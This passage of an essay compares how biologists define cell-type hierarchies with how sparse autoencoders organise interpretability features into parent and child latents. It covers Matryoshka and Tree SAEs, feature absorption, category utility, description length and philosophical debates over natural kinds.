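Even if a parent latent fires whenever its child does, its activation strength can be a poor guide to how much an input has to do with the parent concept. For example, a "tennis" latent might fire strongly on a general picture of a match but weakly on a picture that strongly activates a "tennis racket" latent.

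Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this soft absorption. They compared six kinds of SAE trained on image-processing networks. Most of these SAEs do not record which latents are parents of which, so the researchers linked two latents as parent and child if one was usually active whenever the other was. They then checked whether parents were more general than their children, whether siblings were similar, and whether a parent's activation rose with those of its children.

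Even ordinary SAEs had many sensible groups by these measures. Matryoshka SAEs generally had more consistent activations, but strong child activations still suppressed the parent. The first-letter test misses parents that fire weakly, so there could be a good deal of soft absorption despite the absorption rate of 0.05 on Gemma 2 2B.

The number of levels used in training also did not determine the depth of the hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues tested two types of Matryoshka SAE on embeddings from the image model CLIP. One nests dictionaries of different sizes, as in the work of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues. The other uses the whole dictionary but reconstructs each input several times, with different numbers of active latents.

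| SAE | Parents with a group of children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 225 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 1,372 | 1,147 |

Nesting the dictionary sizes gave fewer parents than ordinary training and almost no third level. Nesting the sparsity gave a much deeper hierarchy, although only its first and second levels differed clearly in generality. These results come from images and may not hold for language models. They also depend on how the researchers identified parents, but the comparison between kinds of SAE changed little when the researchers varied the threshold.

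Some groups reflect the network more than the world. One parent latent for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, probably because CLIP learned from captioned pictures. If the aim is to describe the network, this group may be correct, even though a biologist would reject its equivalent in a cell taxonomy.

### An SAE with an explicit tree

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds parent-child links between latents into the dictionary. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each one a parent in an earlier layer, or an imaginary root if it has none. A child's activation counts only if its parent is also active, so a child can never replace its parent completely. The loss adds up the errors after each layer, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

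The researchers do not know the right parents in advance, so they reassign some latents during training. Every few thousand steps, they move latents that have stopped firing to parents with high reconstruction error per child. For example, if one parent has accumulated an error of 90 and another an error of 30, three of four children would go to the first and one to the second, so that both have an error of 30 per child. Halfway through training, any latents still inactive move to the root, where they can fire freely.

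Cao and colleagues also show why two latents firing together is not enough to identify one as the other's parent. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fired very weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for politics look like its child. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents.

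They therefore added a second requirement, based on a linear probe trained to recognise when the child is active. The probe gives a separate estimate of the child's direction, and both the parent and the child must be among the five latents whose directions are most similar to the probe's. This requirement is not enough by itself either, since the direction of a latent for prefixes such as "mon-" and "poly-" was very similar to the probe for "Monday", presumably because of the shared letters.

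In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, reconstructed activations better, and contained many more pairs that met both requirements. The last result is less independent than the others because Cao and colleagues devised the requirement and also a loss that encourages it. On a Tree SAE, finding parents afterwards by checking which latents fired together worked almost as well as reading them from the tree. The rigid structure also caused many latents to stop firing, and some of the recorded pairs still failed the second requirement.

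The parent recorded for a latent may not be meaningful. Grandien and colleagues tested a different SAE in which each built-in parent had 16 children. Its latents fired together consistently, but many children were more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

### Strict trees and nested prefixes

In a cell taxonomy, each subclass consists exactly of its clusters. A Matryoshka SAE assigns each latent to a portion of the dictionary but doesn't record which latents are parents of others. For example, latent 60,000 comes after latent 12, but this order doesn't show whether one is the parent of the other.

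This is partly an advantage, because features can have more than one parent. When Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues linked latents across ordinary SAEs of different sizes, some had several plausible parents, and the researchers kept only the closest to make the diagram readable. A strict tree would have to put the Einstein latent under only one of "scientist", "German" and "famous person", although all three apply.

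A biologist can redraw the classes of the mouse atlas without changing any of its 5,322 clusters, but changing the nested dictionary sizes in a Matryoshka SAE requires retraining, because those sizes affect what every latent learns. If Peng and colleagues are right that large ordinary SAEs recover parent features when enough latents can be active, nesting may be unnecessary for recovering them.

In all four examples, people chose the number of levels or the settings that produced them.

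| | Groups at each level, or latents up to it | How researchers set the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain atlas | 34, 338, 1,201 and 5,322 | clustering thresholds, resolutions and manual changes |
| Human hypothalamus | 4, 13, 52, 156 and 452 | an initial division, resolutions and merging rules |
| Matryoshka SAE | 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 | fixed before training |
| Tree SAE with four layers | 1,536, 4,608, 13,824 and 24,576 | fixed before training |

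In the Matryoshka SAE, each of the first four portions adds twice as many latents as the one before. The Tree SAE's layer sizes are multiples of 768, the number of dimensions in GPT-2 Small's activations. Neither pattern comes from counting levels in the network. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues chose five levels as a reasonable compromise after also trying three and ten. Three levels gave better reconstructions but more absorption, while ten slightly reduced absorption but made the reconstructions worse and the latents harder to interpret.

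Recording several levels still makes the choice of granularity visible, and researchers can use different levels for different questions. Tadross and colleagues used the 156-group level to locate neurons in slices of the hypothalamus, because they could map those groups to particular regions more confidently. To study body weight, they used the finest level, where genes linked to body mass index were unusually active in 291 of the 452 groups. The same analysis at the 52-group level could have found at most 52 such groups.

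## Arguments over what would make one granularity privileged

Tadross and colleagues used different levels for different questions, so they didn't have to choose between them. A privileged granularity would have to describe the cells themselves best, whatever the question. People who believe one exists can appeal to shared causes, information or history. Pluralists reply that the choice of level can depend only on the user's purpose.

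### Groups that share a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a group can have fuzzy edges and still be a natural kind, meaning that it reflects the world and not only human convention. Onishi and Serpico (2021) discuss his view in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*. In its usual form, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of a kind tend to share many properties, though they need not all share any one of them.
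2. These properties occur together because some mechanism keeps them together.
3. The mechanism is what makes it safe to infer a new member's other properties from the few we have seen.
4. The boundaries of kinds should therefore follow the boundaries of mechanisms.

This gives a rule for lumping and splitting. Doctors should split schizophrenia into two disorders if two mechanisms turn out to cause it, and merge major and minor depression if a single mechanism causes both. A granularity would be privileged if its groups matched mechanisms one to one.

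Slater (2013) applied a version of Boyd's theory to cells in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*. He notes that biologists learn a lot about human muscle cells by studying those of mice, which suggests that something causes the properties of muscle cells to occur together. An obvious candidate is the set of regulatory genes that keep a cell's other genes on or off. Chandelier cells fit this account well, since their RNA, shape and electrical behaviour all distinguish them from other cells.

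Craver objects in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that human conventions always play some part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, partly because people can describe a mechanism in more or less detail. Somatostatin neurons may all share a few regulatory genes that keep them inhibitory, while other regulatory genes differ between supertypes and still others between clusters. A biologist could truthfully report one mechanism, ten or several dozen, so defining cell types by their mechanisms only moves the choice of granularity from the cells to the mechanisms.

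Causes and groups also may not match one to one. For example, the same syphilis infection can produce different diseases in its late stage. The fly's eight types of motion-detecting neuron pose a similar problem, because their RNA differs during development but is nearly the same in adults. A biologist might find eight mechanisms when explaining how the neurons get their different connections, but only one when explaining how adult neurons maintain themselves.

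The same difficulty arises for SAEs, as in the imaginary network that draws animals from fifty attributes. "Giraffe" is a reasonable unit for explaining how the network reads a request, because that one word sets all fifty attributes, but we need the attributes themselves to explain how it draws.

Philosophers have tried to repair the theory. Muhammad Ali Khalidi replaces mechanisms with networks of causes, in which kinds are the highly connected points. Onishi and Serpico argue that human interests still affect which kinds result. Slater, in later work, drops causes altogether and requires only that the properties stay together reliably. Onishi and Serpico think this requirement is too weak to justify some scientific inferences. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the standard objections should not stop us from applying Boyd's theory to diseases.

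Craver's objection is convincing but limited, since he says only that convention plays a part. Once a biologist has decided what to explain and in how much detail, the cells determine how many mechanisms there are. Causes could therefore privilege a granularity for one question but not for every question.

### The most informative level

Most people who see a picture of a chair call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues call this middle level "basic" and argue that it reflects the structure of the world, because properties do not occur in random combinations. For instance, animals with feathers usually have wings. Pieces of furniture have few properties in common, while kitchen chairs share most of theirs with other chairs, so "chair" is the broadest category whose members have a lot in common.

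To test this, they asked 200 students to list the attributes of objects at three levels, such as tool, hammer and claw hammer. Each student had 75 seconds per object, and they counted an attribute only if at least six of the 20 students who saw that object listed it. They also compared objects' shapes and the movements people make when using them, and report that they identified the same level using these measures as they did using the attributes.

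*Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) turned the idea into a formula that measures how much a category label improves our guesses about an object's properties. Two simpler scores had failed. The probability that a winged thing belongs to a category is always highest for the broadest category, since every winged bird is also a winged animal. The probability that a member of a category can fly tends to favour the narrowest category, since robins fly more reliably than birds in general.

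They assume that people guess a property as often as it occurs. If 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, someone who guesses "picture" 60% of the time will correctly predict one for 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of newspapers. If 90% of tabloids have a picture, the figure for tabloids is 81%. A third of newspapers are tabloids, so the label is worth about 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or 0.15. Adding this up over all the listed properties gives the category utility:

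$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_k \left[P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2\right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of all objects that are in category $c$, $P(f_k)$ is the share of all objects that have property $k$, and $P(f_k \mid c)$ is the share of objects in $c$ that have property $k$.

Suppose half the cells in a tissue are inhibitory neurons, a quarter are somatostatin neurons, and an eighth belong to one somatostatin cluster. A biologist lists six genes. All the inhibitory neurons use the first and no other cells do. The next four mark the somatostatin neurons in the same way, and the last marks the cluster. The category utility of the somatostatin neurons is

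$$0.25\left[(1-0.5^2) + 4(1-0.25^2) + (0.5^2-0.125^2)\right] \approx 1.18$$

The middle level scores higher than the inhibitory neurons (0.77) and the cluster (0.69). The label "inhibitory" predicts the four somatostatin genes poorly, and the cluster's label covers few cells and adds only one gene.

The result depends on which genes the biologist lists, however.

| Genes marking each level (broad, middle, fine) | Inhibitory neurons | Somatostatin neurons | One cluster |
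|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 1 | 0.77 | **1.18** | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 1 | **0.49** | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1, 4, 10 | 0.98 | 1.71 | **1.79** |

Each level comes out best with one of the lists, although the cells are the same. Weighting some genes more than others would have a similar effect. Corter and Gluck answer that people have many different goals over time, so accurate information about nearly every property is worth having. That is reasonable for everyday objects, but a cell has thousands of genes, and many of them vary together. The choice of genes also matters in practice, as it did for the upper levels of the mouse atlas.

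The formula scores one category at a time, so comparing complete lists of types requires adding up the scores, which creates another difficulty. If we split the somatostatin neurons in the example into the cluster and the remaining cells, the two parts score 0.69 and 0.56, a total of 1.25, compared with 1.18 for the undivided group. Splitting can never lower the total across a whole level, so the finest list always scores at least as high as any other. Some versions of the formula divide by the number of categories to prevent this, but doing so is another choice about how to weigh detail against simplicity.

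*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn the categories that share the most information with the features of their experiences. Splitting a category cannot reduce this shared information, so the theory needs some limit or penalty to favour a middle level. Rosch wrote that categories should give "maximum information with the least cognitive effort", but a computer that sorts cells has no obvious equivalent of that effort.

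The best defence of a basic level is that very different lists of properties can identify the same one. Experiments with invented categories help to rule out the explanation that people just prefer short or familiar words. Corter, Gluck and Bower, for example, used fictitious diseases in *Basic Levels in Hierarchically Structured Categories*. According to Corter and Gluck, people in such experiments typically learn or name the middle level fastest when its features make it the most useful. For neurons, the corresponding evidence would be that the same level comes out as basic whether biologists list genes, shapes or connections.

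### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) apply a related idea to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They treat an SAE as a code for sending a network's activations to someone else, and prefer the one that needs the fewest bits at a given accuracy. For each token, the sender has to name the active latents and give their strengths, which takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

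bits, where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits used for each strength. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active latents, but naming each one takes more bits, so the total can be lowest somewhere in the middle.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 of the network's own activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, an SAE could have a separate latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this SAE, apparently because they multiplied the terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006. With either figure, the SAE with 25,000 latents has the shortest description, though it reconstructs the activations less exactly than the other two methods.

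They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned tiny fragments of digits, and very large ones learned something close to whole digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is appealing because strokes seem a natural way to break up handwriting, and the training didn't specify them.

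Description length can also be used to decide whether to combine two features. Suppose 10% of inputs are blue and 10% are square. If colour and shape are independent, 1% of inputs are both, and recording which latents are active takes 0.94 bits per input with separate latents for blue and square. It takes 0.95 bits with three latents that never fire together, for blue squares, other blue things and other squares. If 8% of inputs are both, the figures are 0.94 bits for the separate latents and 0.69 for the three. The sparsity penalty is lower with the three latents in both cases, but the description length is lower only if blue and square usually occur together.

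Someone still has to decide how much error the method allows. We can see the effect of that choice by applying the formula to the eight GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained, again with 7 bits per strength.

| Largest error allowed | Dictionary with the shortest description | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 768 | 584 |
| 2.0 | 3,072 | 788 |
| 1.5 | 12,288 | 904 |
| 1.2 | 98,304 | 1,035 |

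In this series, the shortest description always comes from the smallest dictionary that is accurate enough, so the researcher's tolerance for error determines which dictionary size is best. The handwriting experiment also fixed the error in advance. A stronger result would be a dictionary size that stayed best over a wide range of tolerances.

The shortest description can also use more than one level. Every bird is an animal, so a code can first record whether an animal is present and then, only if it is, whether the animal is a bird. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than having separate latents for birds and for other animals. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats description length as a measure of conciseness, which is only one of an explanation's virtues. A short code is not necessarily a faithful account of how the network works.

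### A shared history

Biologists have a further option, because cell types have ancestors. Detlev Arendt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a cell type is a unit of evolution. Their argument is roughly this:

1. New cell types can arise when one ancestral type gives rise to two.
2. The two can become more different only if each can change its gene activity without changing the other's.
3. To do this, each needs its own combination of regulatory genes in control.
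4. A cell type is therefore a group of cells that share such controls and evolve together, partly independently of other cells.

This definition would settle some disputes between lumpers and splitters. A stressed neuron keeps the controls of its type, so it would not count as a new type. A piece of a gradient would also not count as a type if it could not evolve separately from the pieces beside it.

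Yuste and colleagues report that mammals and reptiles have the same major classes of inhibitory cortical neuron. Mouse and human cortical cells also match well at the higher levels of the taxonomy, but often not at the finest. The broad groups therefore seem to be old. The fine clusters are harder to judge, because a cluster found only in mice could be a temporary state or a real type that evolved after the mouse and human lineages separated.

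History does not clearly privilege one level, though. Each branching produces a broader group and two narrower ones, and all three are real parts of the history. Arendt and colleagues require cell types to be separately controlled, which could limit how finely types are split, but control can be separate to different degrees. Two closely related types may share nearly all their regulatory genes, so biologists would still have to decide how much separation is enough.

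*Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems* (Serpico and Guala 2025) offers another account based on history, but it looks at how individual things develop rather than at their ancestry. It pictures a cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Once the cell has entered one valley, small disturbances will not move it into another. Two cells belong to different kinds if they are in different valleys, even if they currently look alike.

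On this view, some gradients appear only because cells were measured once. Intermediate cells might be on their way to one of two stable endpoints, and following them over time would show a clear division. Serpico and Guala make this case for cancer cells, which can change a great deal but tend to settle into states that are hard to reverse. The argument is less convincing for gradients in the adult brain, where most neurons have finished developing and their differences often follow their location. The valleys also branch repeatedly, so they again form a tree. Serpico and Guala accept that human interests help decide which branchings matter.

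It is unclear whether a network's training supplies anything comparable. Researchers can trace a network's history by saving copies of it during training and checking when a feature appears or whether it develops out of an earlier one. But training adjusts one set of weights towards one goal, with no population of competing features that reproduce and no obvious equivalent of the regulatory genes that let one cell type change without the others. One possible test is to train a network further on a narrow subject and see which features change together and which stay the same.

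Feature splitting is not evidence of such a history. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs separately on the same finished network, so the single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE is not an ancestor of the eleven in the largest. A tree of latents from small to large SAEs shows only which ones are similar.

### Choosing a level for a purpose

Pluralists think there is no one correct level. People classify things for different tasks, and different tasks need different distinctions. If no task is more important than all the others, no level is privileged. The philosopher John Dupré makes this argument about species, where an ecologist and a biologist who studies ancestry may need different groups. He calls his view promiscuous realism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists as one of three main positions. It is a form of realism because the different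 groupings can all reflect real similarities.

Yuste and colleagues recommend a practical definition, in which a cell type is a statistical group and each cell has some probability of belonging to it. They also suggest that biologists could keep several versions of the cortical taxonomy, with more or less splitting, for different purposes. But they want all the versions to fit within one framework, with official names and a committee to manage revisions, so they don't think all useful groupings are equally good.

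Lubiana and Nakaya are more permissive in *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*. They would count any explicitly defined class of cells as a cell type if biologists can identify it within a given group of organisms and it is useful in theory. Somatostatin neurons, one supertype and a single cluster could all qualify at once. There would then be no fixed number of cell types, since researchers could always define another useful class.

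In a similar spirit, Leask and colleagues advise matching an SAE's dictionary size to the task, though they admit that their methods cannot predict which size a task needs. Their advice does not depend on Dupré's philosophy, since a researcher could follow it and still hope that a better method will find canonical units.

Pluralism has trouble explaining why some levels are useful for so many purposes. The broad families of cortical neurons help predict electrical behaviour, shape and embryonic origin, and the major classes of inhibitory neuron also match across distantly related species. If a level's usefulness depended only on the purpose, it would be a strange coincidence for the same groups to suit so many purposes. The other proposals can explain this, because shared regulatory genes would make many properties occur together, and a label that predicts many properties will serve many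 purposes.

A pluralist can accept all of this, because Dupré's view includes real similarities. Some of the agreement may also arise because neuroscientists bred mouse lines that mark the broad families, which makes it easier to discover further facts about those families than about groups nobody can label. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it cannot account for the similarities between mammals and reptiles. Still, usefulness for many purposes is a matter of degree, and several levels of a tree could be useful in this way.

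Pluralists have less to explain for SAEs, since no dictionary size has done best on every practical task. A size that did best on many unrelated tasks would be evidence against pluralism, especially if the same latents were useful in all of them.
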